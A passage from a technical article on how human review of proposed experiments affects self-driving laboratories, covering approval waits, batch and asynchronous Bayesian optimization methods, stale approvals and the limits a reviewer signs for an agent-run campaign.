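The Liverpool figure is an average interval based on *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting*, a review that reports about 100 experiments a day for the robot and roughly 50 to 200 for five self-driving platforms. Approving samples one at a time would have broken up the robot's batches, so the real loss would be greater than this average suggests.

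The two fluidic figures come from *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024), which gives 30 to 33 samples an hour as an example of high demonstrated throughput. One reactor took about 100 measurements an hour and could have taken more than 1,200. At 30 samples an hour, a single instrument would need two and a half people reading without a break. Nanowerk (2025) reports that the same research group's newer flow system records a data point for every half-second of reaction time, which gives 20 points where there used to be one. The system never stops running, so there is no pause in which to ask for approval.

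The waits also add up in moderately fast work. The campaign of 151 experiments on live hardware took 20.8 hours. A ten-minute approval for each experiment would have added 25 hours, and the total of 46 hours would have had to fall within the reviewer's working hours, so the campaign would have taken most of a week.

To keep the daytime loss under 5%, an experiment must last more than 19 times as long as the wait, which is a little over three hours here. For longer experiments, the time of day they finish matters more than their length. Under the running example's working hours, a 12-hour experiment approved at 08:10 ends at 20:10, and the instrument sits idle until the next morning, so it is busy half the time. A 22-hour experiment approved at the same time ends at 06:10 and leaves the instrument idle for only two hours.

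Volk and Abolhasani recommend keeping a person between the algorithm and the equipment when experiments are expensive or the equipment can't run for long, because the person can filter out bad conditions and fix problems as they arise. They consider this arrangement impractical for methods that need dense data, such as Bayesian optimization over many settings.

Reviewing experiments one at a time pays for itself only when the mistakes it prevents would be expensive. Suppose an hour of the instrument and an hour of the reviewer each cost $60. Ten minutes of idle instrument time and five minutes of reading then cost $15 per experiment. If the reviewer rightly stops one proposal in fifty, review breaks even when each stopped experiment would have lost $750 on average. A wasted half-hour run costs only $30 plus some solvent. A one-off synthesis from a scarce starting material, or a run that could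 crack a reactor, may well put more than $750 at risk, which would justify the review.

For the slowest experiments, the wait for approval no longer matters, but the wait for results does. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that making and purifying a material can take hours, while measuring it can take from seconds for a spectrum to years for its stability in air. A program that waited for each stability result would run very few experiments, so it has to propose several rounds ahead. A reviewer who approves each experiment separately will therefore still do so without the latest results.

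## Approving a batch

Approving a whole batch at once saves waiting, but the program has to choose every experiment before any of the results come in, so it needs a different way of choosing them.

### Why the highest scorers make a poor batch

The simplest way to fill a batch of q experiments is to take the q candidates with the highest acquisition scores, but these can be near-duplicates because a Gaussian process makes similar predictions for similar settings. In the running example, 60 °C and 18 minutes had an expected improvement of 2.37 percentage points, against 2.17 for 85 °C and 9 minutes. At 62 °C and 17.5 minutes, the model might predict 56.5%, give or take 11.5, for an expected improvement of 2.35. A batch of the two highest scorers would therefore run nearly the same experiment twice and skip 85 °C.

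Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn of this clustering. How much it wastes depends on how strongly the model correlates the yields. Suppose the model gives the two cool candidates a correlation of 0.98 and treats the distant one as independent of both. Those numbers are enough to work through the main selection methods by hand.

### Four ways to choose a batch

The most direct method scores the batch as a whole. Wang, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions*, use the multi-point expected improvement, or q-EI. For a yield that the chemist wants to maximize, it is

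q-EI(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(0, max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q)) − y_best)]

q-EI is the average amount by which the best member of the batch would beat the current record. If two members beat it, only the better one counts. For two independent candidates, q-EI is the sum of their separate scores minus an overlap for the cases in which both succeed. For 60 °C and 85 °C that is 2.37 + 2.17 − 0.56 = 3.98. The two cool candidates score only 2.66 as a batch, because they would nearly always succeed or fail together.

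The batch with the highest q-EI gives the best average outcome under the model if it is the last batch of the campaign, measurements have no noise, and the chemist must finally pick a recipe that has been tested. The exact formula for q-EI is slow to compute even for moderate batches, because it needs q² evaluations of a normal distribution in q − 1 dimensions. Wang and colleagues instead simulate possible results for the whole batch and adjust its recipes step by step to raise the average improvement.

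Cheaper methods build the batch one member at a time. The Kriging believer ("Kriging" is an older name for Gaussian-process prediction) works like this:

1. Choose the candidate with the best ordinary score.
2. Add it to the data as if the experiment had already run and given exactly the predicted yield.
3. Refit the model, choose again, and repeat until the batch is full.
4. Delete the invented results when the real ones arrive.

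In the example, the program first picks 60 °C and 18 minutes and records an invented yield of 56%. The prediction for the neighbour stays at 56.5%, but its uncertainty shrinks from 11.5 points to 11.5 × √(1 − 0.98²) = 2.3. The neighbour now has almost no chance of reaching 62%, and its score drops below 0.01. The candidate at 85 °C still has a score of 2.17, so the program picks it second.

The method can be overconfident because it treats a predicted yield as a measurement. *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds* (Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno, 2026) replaces the predicted yield with one drawn at random from the model's distribution. An uncertain experiment then sometimes enters the data as a success and sometimes as a failure.

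Local penalization does without invented results. González, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization*, lower the scores around each chosen experiment, using an estimate L of how steeply the yield can change. If an experiment yields f(x_j) and the best possible yield is M, the optimum must lie at least (M − f(x_j))/L away. Since nobody knows f(x_j) yet, the program multiplies the score of every other candidate x by the probability that it lies outside that radius:

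Φ((L·‖x − x_j‖ − M + μ(x_j)) / σ(x_j))

Here ‖x − x_j‖ is the distance between the two experiments, and μ and σ are the model's prediction and uncertainty at x_j. Suppose each setting's allowed range has length 1, the steepest predicted slope is 60 percentage points per unit, and M is set to the best measured yield, 62%. If the first experiment did give 56%, no experiment within 0.1 of it could be the optimum. The neighbour is 0.036 away, so its score is multiplied by 0.38.

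| Candidate | Score alone | After Kriging believer | After local penalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C, 18 minutes | 2.37 | Already chosen | Already chosen |
| 62 °C, 17.5 minutes | 2.35 | Under 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 85 °C, 9 minutes | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.15 |

Both methods choose the same pair as q-EI here, but they won't always. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) notes that a batch built one experiment at a time may not be the best set overall.

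Thompson sampling relies on chance to spread the batch out. For each place in the batch, the program draws one complete yield surface at random from those that fit the data and picks the settings where that surface peaks. The draws are independent, so the method suits very large batches, but two draws can land on the same spot, which Sugiura and colleagues count as its weakness. If the three candidates above were the only options, each draw would pick 85 °C roughly 70% of the time, and a batch of two would contain it twice about half the time.

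### What a batch buys and what it costs

Suppose one instrument runs the b experiments of a batch one after another, and the program submits the next batch when the last result is in. The instrument is then busy for a fraction

bT / (bT + W)

of the time. With half-hour experiments and a ten-minute approval wait, that is 75% for single experiments and 96% for a batch of eight. A plate that runs all its members at once takes only T, and the gain there is b results per cycle instead of one.

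The 96% figure holds only if reviewing eight proposals takes no longer than reviewing one. If the reviewer takes five minutes on each, plus the usual five before opening the list, the wait grows to 45 minutes and the instrument is busy 84% of the time. No batch size can raise that figure above 86% unless the reviewer reads one batch while another runs, as in asynchronous methods.

The drawback of a batch is that no experiment in it can be chosen using the results of the others. Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026), in *tidyHEBO*, measured this effect on 19 test problems from the Olympus benchmark by letting their optimizer return up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidates at a time. They compared the area under the regret curve, which adds up a campaign's distance from the best possible result over its course.

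| Batch size | Busy, 10-minute wait | Busy, 5 minutes' reading per proposal | Regret area relative to one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 92% | 83% | 1.10 |
| 8 | 96% | 84% | 1.25 |
| 16 | 98% | 85% | 1.34 |

For this instrument, a batch size of four looks sensible during the day. Going from four to eight adds at most a few percentage points of instrument time, while the regret area grows from 10% to 25% above the sequential value. The batch sizes in the last column are upper limits because the optimizer sometimes returned fewer experiments, so batches that are always full might do worse. Results also varied more from run to run with batches of every size than with sequential experiments.

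Other algorithms tolerate larger batches. *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024) reports nearly linear speedup up to batches of 32, and a gradual decline from there to 128. The two results aren't directly comparable because the optimizers and test problems differ.

The comparison changes at night, when the alternative to a large batch is an idle instrument. If the reviewer approves eight experiments at a time, working hours allow three batches a day, or 24 experiments instead of 15. Four batches of four, followed by one of 30 at 16:50, would fill 46 of the day's 48 half-hour slots. At five minutes per experiment, the reviewer would need two and a half hours to read the evening batch. The program would have to submit it in mid-afternoon, before the day's last results, or the reviewer would have to read faster.

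### How few rounds can be enough

If batches lose so little, a campaign might need only a handful of sign-offs. Theorists have studied this using cumulative regret. If x* is the best possible experiment and the campaign runs x₁ to x_T, where T now counts experiments, the cumulative regret is

R_T = Σ (f(x*) − f(x_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T

If the best achievable yield were 75%, an experiment that gave 56% would add 19 points.

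Li and Scarlett (2022), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, proved that an algorithm can keep this total near its theoretical minimum with at most ⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ + 1 batches, where T is the number of experiments. That limit is four batches for 200 experiments and six for a million.

The algorithm makes its batches grow. With N₀ = 1, batch i contains

N_i = ⌈√(T·N_{i−1})⌉

experiments, and the last batch takes whatever remains. The 200 experiments of the running example would come in batches of 15, 55, 105 and 25. Within a batch, the program repeatedly picks the candidate about which the model is least certain. It can do so before any results arrive, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the experiments are and not on what they yield. When the batch is finished, the program computes a range of plausible yields for every candidate, and discards those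 whose upper limit lies below the best lower limit. The next batch explores the survivors.

If each review took ten minutes, this schedule would finish at about 01:20 on Saturday, about 13 hours later than a campaign that needed only one approval. Reviewing the experiments one at a time would take more than two and a half weeks. But reading the batch of 105 experiments at five minutes each would take almost nine hours, so in practice the reviewer would approve the design after a quick look at the individual experiments.

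The guarantee rests on assumptions that a real campaign may not meet. The yield surface must be as smooth as the chosen model assumes, with a known bound on how rough it can get. The noise must be independent from run to run and have a known scale, which rules out a drifting instrument or a shifted backlight. In a small campaign, the program also has to estimate the model's smoothness from the same few results it is interpreting. The theorem describes how regret grows with T but leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can matter more than anything else at 200 experiments.

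In Li and Scarlett's own test, on two invented surfaces with two settings and 1,000 experiments, their algorithm used four batches, but a method that chose one experiment at a time had the lowest regret. Batches of equal size did much worse than growing ones, which is a problem for a laboratory whose plates always hold 96 wells. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, call such elimination methods ineffective in practice and analyse Thompson sampling instead. Earlier bounds on its regret contained a factor that grew with the batch size. They showed that the batch size only adds a separate term, which becomes relatively small in a long campaign but may dominate in a short one.

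Regret is also a stricter measure than most chemists need. It counts every poor yield along the way, but someone looking for a recipe cares mainly about the best yield found by the end, and a poor yield uses up only materials and instrument time.

*Batched Kernelized Bandits* (Ma, Chen and Scarlett, 2026) showed that, in the worst case, an algorithm that sets each batch size after seeing the previous results does essentially no better than one that fixes all the sizes in advance. A laboratory that wants few, predictable sign-offs could therefore schedule them before the campaign starts, with little loss in theoretical performance.

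### Batch size in practice

Equipment usually determines the size of a batch. In *Process-constrained batch Bayesian approaches for yield optimization in multi-reactor systems* (2024), the reactor has four blocks with separate temperatures and one shared flow rate, so every batch has four experiments at the same flow rate. Wakabayashi and Otsuka's review includes batches of up to four spray-coated samples, 24 alloys, 48 battery electrolytes and 96 reactions.

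Steps within one workflow can also have different capacities. *Autonomous Synthesis for Redox Flow Batteries* (2025), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a team making a fluorenone compound for redox flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. The team mixed the ingredients, then heated the samples in groups that shared a temperature. No single fixed batch size suited both steps, so the team built three versions of batch Bayesian optimization that could handle the difference. In three rounds they found 11 conditions with yields above 90%. Testing every option would have taken about 15 years. Each round used a different version, so the results don't show which one worked best.

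A fixed batch size can be wasteful even when the equipment can take any number of experiments. Nguyen, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Budgeted Batch Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Batch Sizes*, point out that if the acquisition function has two real peaks, a batch of eight includes six weak candidates, while a batch that is too small may miss a peak. Their program counts the peaks and sets the batch size accordingly. In a search for the best heat treatment of an aluminium-scandium alloy, it reached the highest hardness with the fewest experiments of the methods they compared. Using smaller batches when few candidates are worth testing also gives the reviewer less to read.

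Citrine Informatics, which sells software for developing materials, gives customers a ranked list and lets them choose the final batch from it (Venetos, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Citrine Informatics*). Venetos and colleagues argue that with tens or a few hundred results, a chemist can judge better than the model which supplier has run out, which synthesis is practical and which recipe is likely to fail. That seems right for small campaigns, although the argument comes from the company that designed the platform. A ranked list also brings back the clustering problem, because the top five entries may be nearly the same recipe and the user has to notice. Venetos and colleagues expect automatic batch selection to become more useful as data accumulate.

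### Reviewing the list

A reviewer who approves a batch checks its experimental design as well as its recipes. Software can check the layout, the controls and the number of replicates, as it did in the Ginkgo campaign. It should also reject any batch that specifies two flow rates for the four-block reactor before a person reviews it.

Controls need more attention in a batch than in a single run, because one bad stock solution can spoil every member. Wells with a known yield let the chemist tell whether poor results come from a faulty plate or from the recipes. The chemist also has to judge why a batch contains duplicates. Repeating a recipe shows how noisy the measurements are, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that an optimizer may reasonably propose doing so. But two almost identical recipes that nobody intended as copies suggest that the selection method has failed. The page for a batch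 should therefore mark the intended copies and plot all the members alongside past experiments, so that clusters and gaps are visible.

The reviewer may want to approve most of the list and strike out the rest. This loses more than it appears to, because the program chose the experiments to complement one another. In the example, the batch of 60 °C and 85 °C had a joint score of 3.98. If the reviewer strikes out the 60 °C experiment because its 18 minutes clash with another booking, the 85 °C experiment alone scores 2.17. The nearly identical experiment at 62 °C and 17.5 minutes scores under 0.01, because the program is still using an invented result for the 60 °C run, which will never happen. Once the program deletes that result and chooses again, it will pair 62 °C with 85 °C, for a joint score of 3.95.

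The program should therefore recompute the batch whenever the reviewer strikes an experiment. The simplest way is to keep the approved experiments, treat them as pending and fill only the empty places, so that the reviewer has to read only the replacements. If the reviewer objects to a whole region, the program must exclude that region before it refills the batch.

Thompson sampling is the exception because it draws each experiment in the batch independently. Removing one doesn't affect the reasons for choosing the others, and the program can draw a replacement.

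## Keeping instruments busy while proposals await review

In a batch campaign, every instrument waits for the slowest experiment in the batch and then for the next sign-off. Asynchronous design removes the first wait by having the program choose a new experiment as soon as an instrument is free, even while others are pending (chosen but without results yet). An unread proposal is also pending in this sense, so the same methods can keep an instrument busy during review.

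### Choosing before the other results are in

*Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization* (Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) describes the basic loop. All the instruments start on scattered experiments. When one finishes, the program adds its result to the data, refits the surrogate model, and sends the candidate with the best acquisition score to the free instrument. With four instruments, three results are still pending each time the program chooses.

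Experiments in a batch of four are chosen with slightly more information than asynchronous ones, because only the last is chosen with three results pending and the first with none. Alvi, Ru and colleagues (2019) still found, in *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation*, that asynchronous methods did at least as well as their batch versions, even when compared by number of experiments instead of by time.

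The instrument time gained by running experiments asynchronously instead of in batches depends on how much the experiments vary in length. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) calculated the gain for several distributions in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*. If M instruments run experiments that last anywhere between a and b minutes with equal probability, a batch takes (a + bM)/(M + 1) minutes on average, because it lasts as long as its slowest experiment. With four instruments and experiments of 20 to 40 minutes, the average batch takes 36 minutes and the average experiment 30. In a ten-hour day, the batches complete about 67 experiments and the asynchronous loop 80. The gap widens when a few experiments take very long. Kandasamy and colleagues also tuned a neural network on four processors for two hours, with training runs of roughly 4 to 16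 minutes. The batch methods finished 56 to 68 runs and the asynchronous ones 80 to 105.

A laboratory with a single line of equipment can also work this way if its experiments pass through several stations. *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments* (Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow, 2023) compares this arrangement to a conveyor belt. In its illustration, a laboratory with four stations completes nine experiments in the time it would need to run three one at a time. The program must then choose each experiment while the previous three are still in progress.

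### Reading during the run

The delay before a result arrives comes from the instrument, but the delay before an approval arrives comes from a person, and the program can hide much of it behind the instrument's own running time. In the running example, it can submit the next proposal as soon as a run starts. The reviewer decides ten minutes later, the experiment spends 20 minutes in the approved queue, and the instrument goes straight on to it. After each run, the instrument stands idle for

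max(0, W − T)

instead of W, where W is the approval wait and T the length of an experiment. Daytime use rises from 75% to 100%, or from 15 experiments to 20. In exchange, the program chooses each experiment without the result of the one now running.

Computing causes a third delay, the time between a result's arrival and the next proposal, which Sutter, Comas-Leon and colleagues (2026) call decision latency in *Work While They Sleep*. A careful program averages its predictions over many versions of the surrogate model, which make different assumptions about the smoothness of the yield surface and the noise in the measurements, and generating those versions is slow. Sutter and colleagues generate them while the experiment runs, so when the result comes in, the program only has to give more weight to the versions that predicted it well. On 15 test functions and three real datasets, this method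 found equally good results and cut the delay about tenfold for a common type of model and 70- to 110-fold for a more elaborate one.

A reviewer could similarly approve follow-up experiments in advance. While the run at 60 °C and 18 minutes is under way, the program can work out that it would try even lower temperatures and longer times after a high yield, and return to 85 °C and 9 minutes after a low one. It submits both follow-ups, the reviewer signs them within about 15 minutes, and the program runs whichever one fits the result. This keeps the instrument busy while still using the latest result to choose the next experiment. However, the reviewer now reads two proposals for every experiment, and a surprising result may call for a third that nobody has signed.

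### When the reviewer says no

While a proposal awaits review, the program should treat it like a running experiment so that it doesn't propose the same thing twice. If a reviewer rejects the proposal, the program should cancel the pending entry, because no yield will come back for it. Otherwise, the program may avoid that part of the range for the rest of the campaign.

If the reviewer names a region to avoid, the program can treat it as a constraint. For refusals without a clear boundary, Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a method that chemists use for failed syntheses. A second model, trained on yes-or-no labels, estimates the probability that a candidate is feasible, and the program multiplies the candidate's acquisition score by that probability. If past refusals suggest only a 20% chance that the reviewer would accept 60 °C and 18 minutes, that candidate's score drops from 2.37 to 0.47,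 and the program proposes 85 °C instead. These probabilities will be rough when there are only a few refusals to train on.

Rejections also reduce the supply of work. If a reviewer rejects one proposal in ten, the program must submit about 31 to get 28 approved.

### How long the approved queue must be

To cover an approval wait of W, the approved queue must hold W/T experiments, or that number for each instrument if there are several.

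| Gap to cover | Length | Experiments in the queue | Reading time | Results missing when the program chooses the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval wait during the day | 10 minutes | 1 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| Night | 14 hours | 28 | 2 hours 20 minutes | At least 27 |
| Weekend | 62 hours | 124 | 10 hours 20 minutes | At least 123 |

The program chooses the 28th experiment of the night without the results of the other 27. In practice it also lacks the results of the last four or five daytime runs, which finish while the reviewer is reading the list. The weekend list would take the reviewer more than all of Friday to read.

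The problem is minor for slower experiments. Liu and colleagues' 16-hour dye reaction needs one approved experiment to fill a night and four to fill a weekend. A fluidic system that takes two minutes per experiment needs 420 approved experiments to fill a night, more than anyone will read.

### What the missing results cost

Wen and colleagues tested how delayed results affect a search. They fitted a model to 177 real laboratory experiments on conductive coatings with seven settings, then used it as a simulated laboratory that withheld the latest 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 results. They averaged 30 simulated campaigns of 100 experiments for each case. The search took longer to reach the best coating, and regret was higher, when more results were withheld.

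Wen and colleagues compared ordinary expected improvement, a version that allows for measurement noise, and a strategy that cycled between cautious and adventurous choices. All three beat random choice, but none clearly beat the others at any delay. On the mathematical test functions, adding settings to the search hurt results more than adding delay did. They conclude that laboratories should run expensive experiments one at a time and accept more delay for cheap ones.

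Regret per experiment overstates the loss for anyone with a deadline, because a laboratory with eight experiments under way also finishes them much faster. But the simulation provides little evidence about overnight delays, since seven missing results correspond to only three and a half hours of the running example's queue. Takeno and Iwazaki tested Thompson sampling with up to 32 missing results and found the effect of delay mild, particularly with four or fewer missing. However, they built their test surfaces to satisfy their theorem's assumptions, so the program's model was about as good as it could be.

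Researchers have long assumed that an asynchronous program must deliberately avoid the neighbourhood of pending experiments. Alvi and colleagues multiply the score of a candidate x by

min(‖x − x_j‖ / (r + γσ/L), 1)

for each pending experiment x_j. Here r is the expected radius within which the optimum cannot lie, σ is the model's uncertainty at x_j, L is the steepest slope of the yield surface, and γ is a constant. The factor is zero at the pending experiment itself, which the older local penalization did not guarantee. In the example from the last section, with γ = 1, it cuts the score of the neighbour at 62 °C and 17.5 minutes to 12% of its value, where the older method left 38%.

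Riegler and colleagues questioned whether purpose-built methods for handling pending experiments are necessary. They tested two ordinary acquisition functions that ignore pending experiments, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted yield. These matched or beat the purpose-built methods on test functions, a simulator of planetary evolution with up to 20 runs in parallel, a pest-control problem and two machine-learning tasks. The two functions' choices kept about the same distance from pending experiments as a one-at-a-time search keeps from its own recent experiments, so they did not pile up. The penalizing methods tended to explore too much and settle too late.

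An ordinary acquisition function does not keep picking the same experiment if a new result arrives just before each choice, because refitting the model moves the function's peak. This holds for several instruments running side by side, and for one instrument whose reviewer stays one proposal ahead. But when the program fills an evening queue of 28 experiments at once, no result arrives between choices, so the function would pick the same experiment 28 times. For the night, the program still needs a batch method such as the Kriging believer or Thompson sampling.

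### What the theory guarantees

The bounds on regret under delay all use the maximum information gain, γ_n, which is the most that n experiments could reveal about the yield surface. It grows very slowly with n for smooth surfaces.

Kandasamy and colleagues analysed asynchronous Thompson sampling, in which the program draws a new surface for each instrument that frees up and ignores the pending experiments. They proved that after n experiments, the expected gap between the best possible yield and the best one found is at most a constant times

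√(ξ · log(n) · γ_n / n)

The factor ξ measures how much the pending experiments could still reveal. If they could reveal nothing new, ξ would be 1 and the bound would match that of a search that waits for every result. If ξ is 4, the program needs roughly four times as many experiments for the same guarantee. Riegler and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for the ordinary upper confidence bound, although the fixed uncertainty weight in their experiments does not meet the theorem's conditions.

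ξ can grow with the number of instruments unless the campaign opens with experiments placed wherever the model is least certain, which keeps ξ below a constant. A Gaussian process's uncertainty doesn't depend on the yields, so the program can list these experiments before the campaign starts. The reviewer can sign them all at once, since no result will change the list. A campaign could start on a Friday evening and run them over the first nights. Kandasamy and colleagues used random starting points in their tests because nobody knows the smoothness of the surface that early, and a reviewer can sign those in advance too.

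Takeno and Iwazaki's analysis does without the special opening. Suppose the latest Q results are always missing, as with Q + 1 instruments. Earlier bounds on the cumulative regret of Thompson sampling grew in proportion to √Q, which for a night's 27 missing results means a factor of about five. For very smooth surfaces with d settings, the new bound grows no faster than

Q · (ln Q)^(d+1) + √(n · (ln n)^(2d+3))

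Only the first term contains Q. The proof sorts the experiments by how uncertain the model was when it chose them. Missing results can do serious damage only where that uncertainty is high, and the limit on the number of such experiments grows little as the campaign continues. With two settings and 27 missing results, the first term alone is about 970, so the bound is no help for the running example's 200 experiments.

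Both analyses assume that every result arrives in the end. Verma, Dai and Low (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, allow random delays, including results that never come. Their program enters the lowest possible value, here a yield of 0%, for every missing result, and replaces it if the real one arrives before the program has chosen m further experiments. After that, the zero stays. If ρ is the probability that a result arrives in time, the cumulative regret is, with high probability, at most

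(2/ρ) · (C·β_n·√(n·γ_n) + m·B·C²·γ_n)

where B is the largest possible yield, C is a constant, and β_n is a slowly growing allowance for uncertainty. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in ten at random lowers ρ to 0.9, which raises the bound by 11%. But reviewers don't reject at random. When delays depend on the settings, the bound uses the smallest ρ anywhere in the range, so if the reviewer always refuses long runs at low temperature, ρ is zero there and the guarantee disappears. The program has to remove such a region from the search, as it would any other constraint.

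A longer window m catches more late results, but it makes the second term larger because the program has to tolerate longer delays. The same tradeoff applies to approvals.

### Stale approvals

Suppose the reviewer approves 28 experiments for the night, ten of them slow reactions at low temperature. By 20:00, four of those ten have run and given poor yields. The approvals for the other six are now out of date, but running those experiments will still take three hours.

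One remedy for stale approvals is to let them expire if unused, preferably after a set number of new results rather than hours, because a choice cannot go stale while no results arrive. At night, however, nobody is there to approve a replacement for an expired run. In the running example, expiry would do more harm than good overnight, because a stale half-hour run uses some solvent but still adds a data point, while an idle instrument adds none. Expiry is more suitable when materials are scarce or when a result undermines the reviewer's reasons for signing, for example if a low-temperature run leaves solids that could block the tubing.

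The program can also re-rank the approved queue. After each result, it refits its model, rescores the waiting experiments, and runs the best one next. *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023) describes a search for organic laser materials across five laboratories that kept its list of recommendations up to date in this way. Wakabayashi and Otsuka explain that before each ranking, the program filled in plausible results for the experiments still under way. The Acceleration Consortium's *Published in the journal Science, new paper* (2024) reports that the campaign lasted two months and found at least 21 top-performing materials.

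But if the queue holds exactly 28 experiments for 28 half-hour slots, re-ranking only changes their order. All of them will run by morning, including the six that no longer make sense. The order matters if the campaign can stop early, say at a yield of 90%. Otherwise, re-ranking helps only if the reviewer has approved more experiments than can run overnight.

Liu and colleagues used an approved list of candidates in their dye campaign. The approval card listed the sample wells the agent could use, and the agent then chose which of them to measure.

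In the running example, the list could be a grid of nine temperatures from 40 to 120 °C and five times from 2 to 18 minutes. This gives 45 candidates for 28 slots, and every recipe in the allowed range is within 5 °C and 2 minutes of one of them. The program picks one candidate at a time through the night, using all the results so far, and leaves out the 17 that look least useful. Because each choice follows a new result, an ordinary acquisition function is enough. Unless the approval also allows repeats, the choice shrinks from 45 candidates at 18:00 to 18 for the last slot.

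The grid is too coarse for fine-tuning, so later in the campaign the reviewer would approve a narrower one, perhaps in 2 °C steps around 85 °C. Reading 45 candidates at five minutes each takes three hours and 45 minutes, compared with two hours and 20 minutes for a fixed queue. Reviewers will probably go faster, since only two numbers change from one line to the next. They may cross out the hottest, longest runs and approve the rest after a glance, in which case they are approving a range of conditions more than a list of experiments.

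## Approving a campaign by its limits

Once a reviewer has approved a whole campaign, software checks each proposal against the limits, so those limits have to rule out whatever the reviewer would have rejected. The limits don't determine how the program chooses among the allowed experiments, so a reviewer who cares about that has to examine the selection rule too.

### What the limits contain

In the running example, the page that the reviewer signs on Monday morning could have seven entries.

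| Item | Entry | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find the settings with the highest yield of B | An agent may spend experiments on side questions |
| Measure of success | Yield of B, with a rule for spotting failed measurements | Failed measurements enter the data as bad yields |
| Methods | One reactor program and one measurement method, both locked | The program compares yields that aren't comparable |
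| Materials | Named stock solutions, with the date someone last measured their concentration | A weak or mislabelled stock distorts every result |
| Ranges | 40 to 120 °C and 1 to 20 minutes, without the hottest, longest runs | The program can request anything the equipment can do |
| Budget | 200 experiments and 1 litre of stock, ending by Friday at 18:00 | The campaign runs until something runs out |
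| Stopping conditions | A yield of 90%, or five failed runs in a row | The campaign continues after it has succeeded or broken down |

Agents tend to use the freedom an objective leaves them. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 separate sessions of one AI model the same written charter and a week to find, by simulation alone, the best methane-storage material in a database of 12,499 porous crystals. The charter permitted the agents to modify crystal structures but did not ask them to. Eight did, and they built 2,253 hypothetical materials. Some laboratories would welcome this, but the one agent that centred its campaign on modification reported none of the ten best materials in Kim's reference calculation. A reviewer who wants only a search of the database should say so in the charter.

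The measure of success needs a rule for failed measurements. Liu and colleagues used the ratio of the product's signal to that of an internal standard, a compound added to every sample in the same amount to correct for uneven dilution. When they later reran their dye campaign in simulation, they told the agent to treat a measurement as invalid if the standard's signal was too weak, retry it once, and exclude the sample if the retry also failed. Such a rule could have kept the two false scores of 180° out of the ethanol-and-detergent search. The team also locked the measurement method, because signals are comparable only within one method.

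A list of allowed materials protects the campaign only if the list is right. In Kim's study, 15 of the 16 agents named the same copper compound as the best material. Its database entry lacked the charged molecules that fill the space between the compound's layers, so the simulation treated that space as room for methane. Seven of the eight agents that had to pass seven checks, including recalculating their best result, still chose this entry. The recalculation gave the same wrong number. Kim had found the fault before the launch by checking whether the charges in each entry balanced, and had left it in to see whether the agents would notice. A laboratory should run that kind of audit before anyone signs the list. In the dye campaign, nobody had independently measured the concentration of the hypochlorite stock, which two of the six oxidant systems used.

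Separate ranges for temperature and time allow every combination of the two, including bad ones. *Safe-SDL* defines the allowed region as a set of conditions of the form c(x) ≤ 0 that must all hold, where x describes the state of the equipment. For the reactor, with temperature T in °C and time t in minutes, the ranges give four conditions: 40 − T ≤ 0, T − 120 ≤ 0, 1 − t ≤ 0 and t − 20 ≤ 0. A fifth can remove the hot, long corner:

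(T − 40)/80 + (t − 1)/19 − 1.6 ≤ 0

Each fraction runs from 0 to 1 across its range. At 120 °C and 20 minutes the left side is 0.4, so the software rejects the run, but 12 minutes at 120 °C is still allowed. The condition removes 8% of the original region. If the chemist has drawn the line in the wrong place, the program can't find any better yield beyond it. The main sign of this mistake would be a best result right beside the line.

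A budget has to cover each resource that could run out and count it correctly. Kim gave each agent 1,610 hours of processor time, 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and $280. The software warned agents at 75% of the spending limit and stopped them at 100%. Twelve of the 16 agents reached the spending limit, and none ran until the deadline. In an earlier trial, re-reading stored text had accounted for 59% of the cost, which a limit on billable tokens would largely have missed. The cluster's scheduler had also reported less than half of the processor time the agents used.

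Stopping conditions should also cover when an agent may finish early. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems whose campaigns end at preset limits on time, cost or number of experiments. The agent can stop sooner only if its justification passes a check. The software also rejects any configuration the agent has already tried. That suits a simulation, but a laboratory needs repeats to detect noise and failed samples, so its limits should cap repeats instead of banning them.

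### The Toronto campaign

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of approval on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Their plate held 28 samples from the dye reaction, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent had proposed the screen, chemists had reviewed it, and people had prepared the plate by hand. The agent then chose which samples to inject, in what order, and which to repeat.

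The researcher told the agent what the campaign required, and the agent drafted the limits. The software checked the method against the instrument's requirements, then showed the researcher an approval card with the limits, including the budget of 20 injections and the allowed wells (sample positions on the plate). If the researcher had denied the request, nothing would have reached the instrument, and the agent could have revised the draft. Letting the agent write the first version of its own limits saves the researcher time, but it means the wording of the objective deserves a careful reading.

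Once the researcher had approved the campaign and switched on the agent's access, each request went through several checks:

1. Software on the laboratory's server checked the emergency stop, the switch, the approved limits and the method.
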